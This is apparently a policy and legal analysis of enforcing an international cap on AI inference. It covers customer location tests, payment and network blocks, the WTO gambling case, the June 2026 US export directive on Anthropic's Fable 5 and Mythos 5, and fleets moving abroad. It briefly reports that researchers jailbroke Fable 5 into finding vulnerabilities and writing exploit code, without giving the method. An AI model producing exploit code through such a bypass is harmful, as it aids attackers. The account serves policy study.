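Suppose a German tourist uses an AI assistant during two weeks in a non-party. If the tourist uses a phone with a German SIM card, the VAT rules place them in Germany. If they use a laptop in the hotel, the IP address points to the non-party, but the billing address and the bank both point to Germany, so the rules still place them there. The rules presume that a customer using a service in a place such as a hotel lobby or internet café is located there, but only if the customer has to be there to receive the service. That applies to the hotel's own Wi-Fi but not to an assistant that works anywhere. VAT thus depends on where the customer lives rather than where they are. This would work tolerably well for an inference limit, although a visitor from a non-party could keep using an unrestricted model while in Germany.

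**A multinational's shared account.** Suppose the German manufacturer buys one account for all its staff, and its Kenyan operation is a branch rather than a separate company. The supplier must first consider the nature and use of the service, and then the contract, the order form, the VAT number and who pays. If none of these identifies the branch, or if nobody can tell how much each office uses, the supplier may treat the headquarters as the customer, so that the engineer in Kenya counts as German.

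That makes no difference to the limit here, because both countries are parties. But a company headquartered in a non-party country could buy one account there and share it with thousands of employees in party countries. To prevent this, the provider or the employer would have to record each user's location rather than each contract's.

**An agent on a foreign server.** A person in Kenya runs an agent on a rented server in Singapore, and the agent calls a model all day. The IP address points to Singapore, but the owner's billing address and bank both point to Kenya, so these two matching items still correctly place the owner there. This no longer works if the owner subscribes to an agent company that buys the inference itself, because the model provider's records then show only the agent company.

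Ansari describes a related difficulty with identity checks. For training, these checks usually cover large customers who commit to long jobs, but inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many generated by programs. Providers could not realistically investigate where every request came from. So the agent company would have to check its own customers and pass on their countries, and the provider would have to refuse resellers that did not do this.

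### Payments, app stores and network blocks

If a foreign provider refuses to check its customers, a party can still act on the companies that connect the provider to them.

Blocking payments is probably the best place to start. The United States did this for online gambling with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, under which payment companies must set up procedures to identify and block payments to illegal gambling sites. AI inference may be easier to restrict this way, since heavy use costs money and the customers who buy the most computing pay the most. Free services would not be affected, and customers could avoid the block by using resellers, cryptocurrency or an affiliated company abroad.

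App stores are a convenient place to enforce the limit because there are few of them, and a government can order them to remove an app for one country. This would reduce casual use, but the same model may still be available through a web browser, and businesses that use an API don't need the app.

Network blocks are the least precise of these tools. Blocking Cloudflare's shared addresses would cut off many unrelated websites, and the block could not distinguish inference run in a non-party from inference run at home. A request can also enter through a permitted address and run abroad, as with AWS's global profiles. The party would then need to order the provider to use a different setting. Users can also get around many blocks with VPNs.

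### What happened with online gambling

The closest precedent for a ban on an imported online service is a dispute between the United States and Antigua and Barbuda. The United States prosecuted foreign companies that offered online gambling to Americans, which prompted Antigua to complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to a US International Trade Commission article. Antigua claimed that the United States had broken its commitment to free trade in recreational services under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in which WTO members promise to open particular sectors to foreign suppliers.

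Antigua began the case in 2003, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on it in 2005. It found that the US list of commitments covered gambling. It also found that a ban on remote supply limits both the number of suppliers and the quantity of the service, because it is in effect a quota of zero. GATS does not allow such limits in a sector that a member has fully opened.

The United States raised a defence under Article XIV(a), which permits measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The panel rejected the defence because the United States had not held consultations with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding and accepted that three federal laws, the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act, were necessary for those purposes.

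The defence then failed on horse racing. The opening clause of Article XIV forbids members to apply such measures in a discriminatory way. Because of another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, the United States could not show that it applied its bans on remote betting on horse races to domestic companies as well as foreign ones.

Antigua gained little from its victory. IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) reports that in December 2007 arbitrators put its losses at $21 million a year and allowed it to seek permission to recover that sum by suspending American intellectual property rights. The United States had argued for a figure of $500,000, and the arbitrators disagreed among themselves about how to calculate the losses, according to ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*. By 2017 Antigua said it was owed about $200 million and had been offered about $2 million, according to IP-Watch's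 *US Misrepresentations Called Antigua Online Gambling Case* (2017). The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists the case as "Pending".

A non-party could bring the same kind of case against a party that blocked its AI services. The two sides would first argue over whether the party's GATS commitments, many written long before today's AI, cover such services. If they do, a public-order defence looks promising, since preventing an AI catastrophe is at least as important as restricting gambling.

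The party can also avoid the horse-racing problem by holding its own providers to the same limit. An exemption for a favoured national company would recreate the problem. A party that accepted AI services from other parties but refused them from non-parties might also face a claim of discrimination. The party would be safer admitting any provider that accepts the limit and its inspections, wherever the provider is based.

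A law that binds customers might carry less legal risk than one that binds foreign suppliers. The lower panel in the gambling case found that restrictions on consumers did not count as forbidden limits on suppliers or quantities. The Appellate Body did not rule on the point, so it remains uncertain.

Newer trade agreements add constraints beyond those in GATS. Many include promises to let data cross borders and not to require local storage or processing, as Meltzer (2023) explains in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*. These promises have exceptions for legitimate aims such as consumer protection and privacy. A party would have to fit its import rule into the exceptions or renegotiate the agreements.

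The small sums in the gambling case should not reassure every government. The United States could withstand losing to Antigua, but a small party that blocked American AI services might face retaliation too severe for it to bear.

### Free expression and access to information

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". An answer from a foreign model is information, so a rule that keeps it out restricts this freedom. Supporters of a limit can reply that the covenant permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security or public order. They can also argue that a cap on computing does not depend on what anyone says or reads. This second argument doesn't apply to a limit on particular uses, because enforcing one requires someone to judge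 what people are asking.

Critics could also object that the means of blocking foreign AI would be useful for censorship. Article 4 of China's interim measures, for example, requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that harms the nation's image. A foreign service that breaks this rule faces the same technical measures as one that breaks any other rule. If a government blocked a model and cited an inference limit, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

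The best response is to leave network blocks out of the agreement and rely on duties for providers, business customers and payment companies. Some individuals would then keep using foreign models through VPNs. This is probably worth accepting while personal use remains a small share of all inference, because network blocks would require every party to build a system for filtering its residents' internet traffic.

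Countries with few data centres have a different complaint, because they import nearly all their inference and could lose access to it almost completely, while a party with a large serving fleet would have to ration its own. Other parties could supply them, but the treaty itself would have to reserve capacity for this. Otherwise, importing countries would depend on the goodwill of the few states that host the chips.

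## When a provider serves users abroad

In the reverse case, the United States has joined the limit, Kenya and Germany have not, and the provider runs its models in Ohio. When the engineer in Kenya asks about the machine part, all the computing takes place in a country that has joined, and only the text of the answer leaves that country.

A cap on computing capacity already covers this request, because inspectors count the chips in Ohio no matter who uses them. The parties might still want providers to turn foreign users away, either to reserve the best models for states that accept the limit or to keep dangerous abilities from people whom no party can prosecute. The United States used its export-control law to try something similar for eighteen days in June 2026. That attempt raised the question of whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export when the model's weights never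 leave the country.

### Weights, technology and services

A provider can deal with a foreigner in three ways that the law may treat differently.

**Exporting weights** means sending a copy of the model abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some model weights on the US control list. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it does not enforce.

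**Releasing technology** means revealing controlled technical information to a foreigner, even if nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague from India, US law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export".

**Selling a service** means doing work for a foreign customer and sending back the result. The provider keeps the machinery and the knowledge of how it works.

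An API request looks most like a service. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

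At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the requirement that Anthropic obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

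Under the export rules, a "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. That included some of Anthropic's staff and an unknown share of its users, because the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

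Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among the users cut off. It was evaluating Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the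 same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but other laboratories could repeat them.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks", and Lutnick now considered the safeguards appropriate for certain trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because it had so few customers that the government could name each one.

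The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and this classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the directive before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that no other department had reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

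### The argument that access is an export

To justify the directive under export law, the government needed four claims to be true:

1. The Commerce Department may impose a licence requirement by private letter.
2. An AI model is the kind of item that export law covers.
3. A foreigner who uses the model over a network receives an export.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify a rule for every foreigner.

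Lutnick relied on two powers to act by letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

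Commerce has used letters of this kind fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter covering every foreigner was new, and it fits badly with a regulation that applies to a short list of countries. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act.

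Mayer Brown's lawyers write that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The 2018 Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, which Lutnick's letter did not identify.

The regulations also exempt software that has been widely disseminated, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls a plausible way out for Anthropic. If using Fable through an API counts as receiving the model, then Anthropic had arguably already given it to the public, and the exemption might apply. If API use does not count as receiving the model, there was no export, and Anthropic does not need the exemption.

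**Access as an export.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had answered companies' questions about cloud computing three times. Its first opinion (BIS, 2009), as DeButts (2014) summarises it, decided that selling computing capacity to customers who run programs on it falls outside the export rules, as long as the seller does not itself export controlled software or technology. A second opinion, of January 2011, dealt with deemed exports and said that a cloud provider does not need a licence for its foreign administrators merely because they maintain machines that hold customers' data.

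The third opinion covers the case most like an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) considered online stores whose customers use all of a program's functions in the cloud but never download it. The bureau again found no export. Companies relied for years on the three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

The first two opinions also leave the customer with most of the duty to comply, as Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) points out. The 2026 directive put the duty on the provider, which had to know who its customers were.

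For a foreigner already in the United States, the government must rely on the concept of a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS explained the term in a 2016 rule: briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sends and receives text but never sees the weights, architecture or code. The essay concludes that if this is not a release, Commerce had no authority to bar foreigners inside the country.

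For the engineer in Kenya, the government could instead rely on the ordinary meaning of an export, which is sending something out of the country, but Anthropic would be sending only the answer.

The government's most promising reply is that a provider that lets foreigners use a model gives them the means to copy it through distillation. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights but picks up some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

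Harvard Law Review's essay gives two answers. First, under the 2016 rule, theoretical access is not a release, and distillation is something a user might do later. Second, the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export.

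The object-code comparison is weaker for users abroad, because a company that sends object code to Kenya exports it. Still, distillation is a poor reason to ban all access, because it takes a huge number of questions and the engineer asks only a few each day. A limit on each customer's use, with checks for the patterns that distillation produces, would fit the danger much better.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, which avoids the problem of release by treating the model's answer as the export. An answer that explains how to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, and the provider clearly sends it to the user. The 2009 opinion is compatible with this theory, since it exempts the service only if the provider does not export controlled technology along with it.

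This theory is convincing for a small number of dangerous answers, but it can't easily support a ban on the whole model, because most answers have nothing to do with weapons. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than any category of answer.

Together, the objections to the directive are stronger than the case for it. Mayer Brown's lawyers add that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. This weakness is specific to the statute behind the directive and doesn't rule out controlling a service under a different law, as US sanctions on Russia already do for some cloud services.

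### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, is the only company known to have tested these arguments in court. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and used Fable 5 to build and run them. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in the federal court in Washington, DC, and asked the judge to set the directive aside. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

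Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. Congress has barred presidents from using the main sanctions statute to restrict trade in such materials.

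Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored foreign access, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court never ruled, so the case set no precedent on whether remote use of a model is an export, and the government never had to defend its reading before a judge.

### Location, nationality or ownership

A provider that has to exclude foreigners needs a test for who counts as foreign. The main candidates are the user's location, the user's citizenship, and the ownership of the company that pays.

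OpenAI restricts access to its API by location. It publishes a list of the countries and territories where customers may use the API, and it can block or suspend accounts that connect from anywhere else. Lutnick's directive used nationality instead, with an exception for permanent residents. Anthropic added an ownership rule in September 2025. It refuses to serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell, such as China, even if the customer operates elsewhere.

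These tests can give different results for the same customer. In the examples below, the United States is a party, Kenya and Germany are not, and the provider must exclude whoever counts as belonging to a non-party.

| Customer | Location | Nationality | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan engineer in Nairobi, employed by the German manufacturer's subsidiary | refused | refused | refused |
| Kenyan on a work visa at an American company in Texas | admitted | refused | admitted |
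| American living in Nairobi, with a personal account | refused | admitted | admitted |
| German manufacturer's Texas subsidiary, with American staff | admitted | admitted | refused |

**Location** is the easiest to check, because providers can use the same evidence they use for VAT, but it is also the easiest to fake. A location rule also does nothing about a company from a non-party that opens an office in a party and works from there.

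Nationality is much harder to check. IP addresses and bank accounts don't show a user's nationality. To check it, a provider would have to collect identity documents from all its users, including its own country's citizens. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy during the dispute so it could collect citizenship data.

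Business accounts complicate this further, because the provider often knows the employer but not the employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every program that could call the models and to confirm whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates had access. A company would then have to divide its teams by citizenship, as Legion would have had to do.

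A nationality test is also a poor fit for the aims of an inference limit. It would exclude a Kenyan living in Texas, whom American authorities can investigate and prosecute, but allow an American in Nairobi, who is largely beyond their reach.

An **ownership** rule covers the foreign office that a location rule misses. The provider can check ownership in corporate registers once for each company, rather than once for each user. But registers are often out of date, and owners can hold 49% and keep control through contracts or loans. The rule also needs to define indirect ownership. Suppose a company in a non-party owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of an AI start-up. The parent controls the start-up through two majorities, but its economic share is only 36%. Whether the start-up is "majority-owned" depends on whether the rule counts control or economic share.

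An ownership rule doesn't affect individuals, so a provider would have to combine it with a location rule. Together, the two rules would catch most large commercial users with a tolerable burden. The provider would also have to refuse the Texas subsidiary, even though its staff and computers are all in a member country. A treaty might reasonably let providers serve such a company if the company accepts inspection.

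### Writing a duty to exclude users in non-parties

A treaty could avoid the American legal dispute by not using the word "export". It could instead forbid providers to give customers in countries outside the treaty "access" to certain models, and define access to include answers sent over a network. Each party would then need a domestic law that lets its authorities impose this ban. In the United States, a new statute would remove the objections based on the existing one, but someone could still argue that the Constitution protects the exchange of information with foreigners.

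The June shutdown is weak evidence that exclusion is impractical. Anthropic had 90 minutes to separate foreigners from Americans under a nationality test it had never prepared for, and it failed. Anthropic and other providers routinely exclude whole countries by location. A treaty that based exclusion on location and ownership, and gave providers several months to prepare, would avoid most of the problems that led Anthropic to disable the models for everyone.

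Penalties would still need careful design. Anthropic faced possible criminal charges if even one foreigner gained access, and no real-time check could have ruled that out. A provider facing that risk will block far more people than the rule requires. The treaty could instead require reasonable checks and punish providers that skip them. Tax authorities take a similar approach when they accept two matching pieces of evidence about where a customer lives.

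For the most dangerous models, a list of approved customers would work better than any test for excluding people. The second letter took this approach with Mythos and covered the approved organisations' foreign employees too, which solved the nationality problem within those organisations. A list is practical for dozens or perhaps thousands of organisations, but not for a public assistant. The treaty should put safety testers on the list from the start, including those from non-parties, so that a restriction does not stop an evaluation halfway through, as happened in Britain.

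The duty would also have to apply to resellers, since customers could use Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Some people would still get access through unauthorised resale.

Excluding foreign users would achieve little if they could get the same capabilities elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, so a ban on foreign use of Fable alone would have kept little from a foreign attacker who could use Kimi. Exclusion protects most when the parties' models can do something that no model outside the treaty can. Where the models are roughly equal, refused customers would mostly move to providers in countries outside the treaty, where inspectors don't count the chips.

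## When a provider moves its serving fleet to a non-party

A provider that reaches its limit at home can also move its serving fleet to a country that has not joined the agreement. Inspectors in its home country then count fewer chips, while the world may be running almost as much inference as before the limit.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the new activity that a limit causes in non-parties, divided by the reduction in parties:

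*leakage* = *new activity in non-parties* ÷ *reduction in parties*

Suppose a cap cuts serving in state A from 100 units to 60, and 30 of those 40 units move to non-party C. Leakage is then 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and the world total falls by only 10 units.

In practice both numbers are uncertain. If C would have added 12 units anyway, the limit caused only 18 of the 30, and leakage was 45%. If providers in A secretly kept 10 of the 40 units running, the true reduction was 30 and leakage was 100%.

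The 30 units may instead belong to a rival in C that won customers from the provider that left. Someone then has to judge whether the rival's service replaces the old one. Lu (2026) faces the same problem in *GreenPassport* when comparing the carbon emissions of local and imported inference, and treats two services as comparable only if they can do the same work with compatible models, memory, data-transfer rules and response times.

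Leakage is a good measure for a cap on quantity but a poor one for a ban on a particular model. A few hundred chips abroad may be enough to serve the banned model to the people who most want it, and they would barely change the leakage ratio.

### What distance costs

A round trip to a data centre 10,000 km away takes at least 100 milliseconds through glass fibre. If the model needs 10 seconds to generate its reply, the distance adds about 1% to the total time. The user experiences this delay once, at the start, because the tokens then arrive in a steady stream.

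In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) model where companies could build data centres if they sent computing work abroad instead of waiting for electricity at home. They assume that cables run 20% further than the direct distance and that processing adds 5 milliseconds, which brings the same trip to 125 milliseconds. They allow most services a delay of 100 milliseconds, so a data centre can be up to about 7,900 km from its users. Halving the allowed delay shortens that range to 3,750 km, but the share of delayed data centres that still lack a site rises by only about 3%.

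Distance barely slows long agent tasks. If an agent's model is abroad and its tools are at home, every exchange between them has to travel that distance, but ten exchanges add only a second to a job that may take minutes. Almost any delay is acceptable for batch work, such as summarising a million documents overnight.

Voice assistants have much less room for delay, because people notice a pause of a few hundred milliseconds in conversation, and machine control has the least. Qu and colleagues keep robot control, real-time machine vision and safety-critical autonomous systems near their users, and assume that these make up 5% of computing demand. If that assumption is roughly right, distance alone will prevent very little inference from moving.

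### A simulation of inference that moves

Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, tested how much inference an operator would move to get cheaper or cleaner electricity. In their model, a request goes from the user to a nearby service node, which passes it to chips that may be far away. The total delay is:

*delay* = *user to service node* + *m* × *service node to chips* + *queue* + *computing time*

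Here *m* is the number of exchanges between the service node and the chips. An operator may use a site only if the total stays within the task's delay budget.

The simulation covers ten places, including Virginia, Frankfurt, Singapore, Dubai and Beijing, hour by hour. For each kind of task in each place, it discards the sites that are too slow. It ranks the rest by electricity cost, carbon emissions, delay and the cost of moving the work, then fills the best sites up to capacity. Luo and Yang took delays and data-transfer prices from Microsoft's Azure cloud where they could. They assumed the mix of tasks and the capacity of each site.

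| Kind of task | Delay budget | Share run at sites favoured for their energy |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive chat and coding assistants | 100–300 milliseconds | almost none |
| Standard online questions | 0.5–1.5 seconds | 13.2% |
| Background agents | 5–60 seconds | 68.7% |
| Offline batch work | minutes to hours | 79.1% |

The shares come from a run in which Luo and Yang loosened every budget by half. In that run, 37.8% of demand, weighted by energy, left its local site, and electricity costs fell by 9.9%. About 23% moved with the tightest budgets and just over 51% with the loosest. Higher costs for moving work reduced the share from 37.8% to 28.9%.

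These shares are not estimates of leakage, because some of the work never crossed a border. The two largest flows ran in opposite directions between Virginia and Oregon and together carried about 9% of the workload. Luo and Yang also present their results as illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts.

Under an inference limit, more work might move than in the simulation, because the reward would be larger. The simulated operator saves about a tenth of its electricity bill, whereas a provider at its cap could serve customers it would otherwise have to turn away. Standard online questions mostly stayed local in the simulation because moving them saved too little. Their latency budget of at least half a second leaves room for a 100-millisecond trip.

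Some of the drawbacks that discouraged movement would also shrink. Chips keep intermediate results from a conversation in memory, and if the next message goes to another country, the chips there must recompute them. A provider that moves its whole fleet avoids most of this recomputation because each conversation runs entirely in the new country.

Other simplifications make movement look too easy. Luo and Yang discuss laws that keep data in a country, but their simulation leaves these laws out. It also sends work only to data centres that already exist. A company with fleets in both a party and a non-party could do the same by changing its routing, up to its spare capacity in the non-party. Moving more work would require more chips, buildings and power there.

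### What holds a fleet in place

**Chips** are probably the tightest constraint if the countries that have most of them join. According to data from the research group Epoch AI, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance in 2025 and China had about 15%. Suppose both join and cut their serving by 40%. Out of every 100 units in the world, their 90 would fall to 54, a reduction of 36. All other countries have 10 units between them, so even if all those chips were idle and available, they could replace only 10 of the 36 at first, which is 28% leakage. If those chips were already busy, non-parties would have to add 27 units to their existing 10 for leakage to reach 75%.

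These shares cover clusters used for training as well as inference, so the calculation is rough. It also depends on which states join. If European states adopted a cap without the United States, their providers could find most of the world's chips in a non-party, often in data centres run by companies they already use.

A provider that has to switch off 40% of its fleet under the cap owns hardware that is worth little at home but a great deal in a country without a limit. Parties would have to stop it from shipping those chips there, as well as ban new sales to non-parties. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, expects such controls to become more effective over time, because chips break down and become obsolete. It argues that no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art replacements if the United States, China and their close allies all belonged.

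**Electricity and construction** slow a move by years. Qu and colleagues report that companies can usually open a very large data centre within one or two years, while new transmission lines take four to eight. These delays already push computing out of rich countries. New data centres in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, wait five to seven years for a grid connection.

When Qu and colleagues modelled moving data centres to better sites, nearly 90% of the capacity that moved came from the United States and Europe. In the scenario with the slowest growth in AI, 46.7% of the relocated capacity went to Canada and 17.8% to Norway. Construction cost 44–47% less than building at home with on-site power plants, but that figure excludes the chips, so the percentage saving on a whole AI data centre would be smaller. The model also leaves out data security. The more important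 problem for a provider trying to escape a limit is that Canada and Norway might well become parties to it. The remaining sites would be worse on cost, power or safety.

**The weights** are easy to copy abroad but hard to protect there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy in less than 15 minutes. Once the copy is abroad, another government can order a search of the building, pressure the staff or seize the machines. Providers with the most valuable models have the most to lose, so they might send older models abroad first and keep the best at home. Companies serving models with published weights don't have this worry.

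**Data-residency law** prevents some customers from having their data processed abroad. Luo and Yang note that rules for finance, healthcare, government and large companies often restrict which countries may process data. A hospital that must keep patient records in its home country, for example, cannot use its provider's servers in a non-party. Most consumer chat and much programming work face looser rules, so a provider could move that work and use its allowance at home for the customers whose data must stay.

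Staff matter less for inference than for research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that a few leading researchers who emigrate could greatly strengthen a non-party's AI programme. Running a finished model requires on-site technicians, but engineers can update the software from anywhere. If those engineers and the company's managers stay in the party state, its government still has jurisdiction over them and may also be able to regulate the company on the basis of its nationality.

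Access to customers could give a provider a stronger reason to stay. If a party lets its residents buy inference from anywhere, a provider can move its chips abroad and keep its whole business, but if the party restricts imports, a provider that leaves loses its home market. The MIRI team recommends banning imports of AI services from non-parties, partly to stop those services from undercutting companies that accept the limit. A ban would do little to deter a provider whose customers are already mostly in non-parties.

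### Where the fleet could go

Several countries other than the largest AI powers are building computing capacity on a scale that could matter. We can only guess whether any would stay out of a treaty.

The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI data center campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Much less has been built so far. The first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, whose first 200 megawatts (MW) were due to start in 2026, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

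War has made the site less attractive. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Reuters' sources said officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and may put some buildings underground.

The Emirates also depend on the United States for chips. To get them, they agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. If the United States joined an inference limit, it could presumably make compliance another condition of chip sales. A country with land, power and money can therefore still be a poor place for a provider to escape the limit.

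Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW and said in September 2026 that the work was on schedule, according to the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). The newspaper also reports that the Gulf projects rely on foreign partners.

Malaysia has more capacity in operation. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters report, cites an estimate by the property consultancy JLL that capacity in the state of Johor will grow eightfold to 7,000 MW. That implies about 875 MW today, for data centres of every kind. Such plans are uncertain. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Arizton counts a pipeline of only 6 GW for all of Southeast Asia.

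Johor also shows how a host can become reluctant. Residents have protested, and the state has banned the two categories of data centre that use the most water. Hsiao (2026), in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, reports a forecast that data centres could take about 40% of the state's electricity demand by 2035. Developers are still investing. The Singapore-based company DayOne has doubled its financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit, about $7 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

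American providers have shown they are willing to serve from such places. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google lead the latest expansion of AI computing in Malaysia. Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* puts the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle in the country at $23.3 billion. None of them was escaping an inference limit, so their investments show that a move is feasible, but not how many providers would move because of a limit.

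### What happened after earlier restrictions

Much of Johor's data centre growth resulted from a pause in neighbouring Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land, water and electricity. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) describes a rapid migration to Johor and to Batam in Indonesia.

Singapore had been adding about 150 MW a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*, so three years without approvals held back perhaps 450 MW. In February 2024, the data company DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 MW in Johor and dated most of it to the previous three years. Johor therefore added at least 750 MW, and dividing that by Singapore's 450 MW gives a rough leakage rate of more than 160%.

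The true rate was certainly lower, because DC Byte's total includes projects that developers had only begun to plan, and Johor's cheap land and power would have attracted some of them anyway. Still, the case suggests that leakage can be very high when the alternative site is close, the host is eager and anybody can buy the equipment. An inference limit backed by chip controls would remove the third condition.

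Singapore's government restricted construction of new data centres but let existing ones keep running. The country still had about 1,000 MW of data centre capacity in 2021, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). A treaty that froze serving capacity at its current level would resemble this case, and most of the leakage would come from new fleets that providers built abroad. If the treaty forced deep cuts, providers would also have a reason to move the chips they already had.

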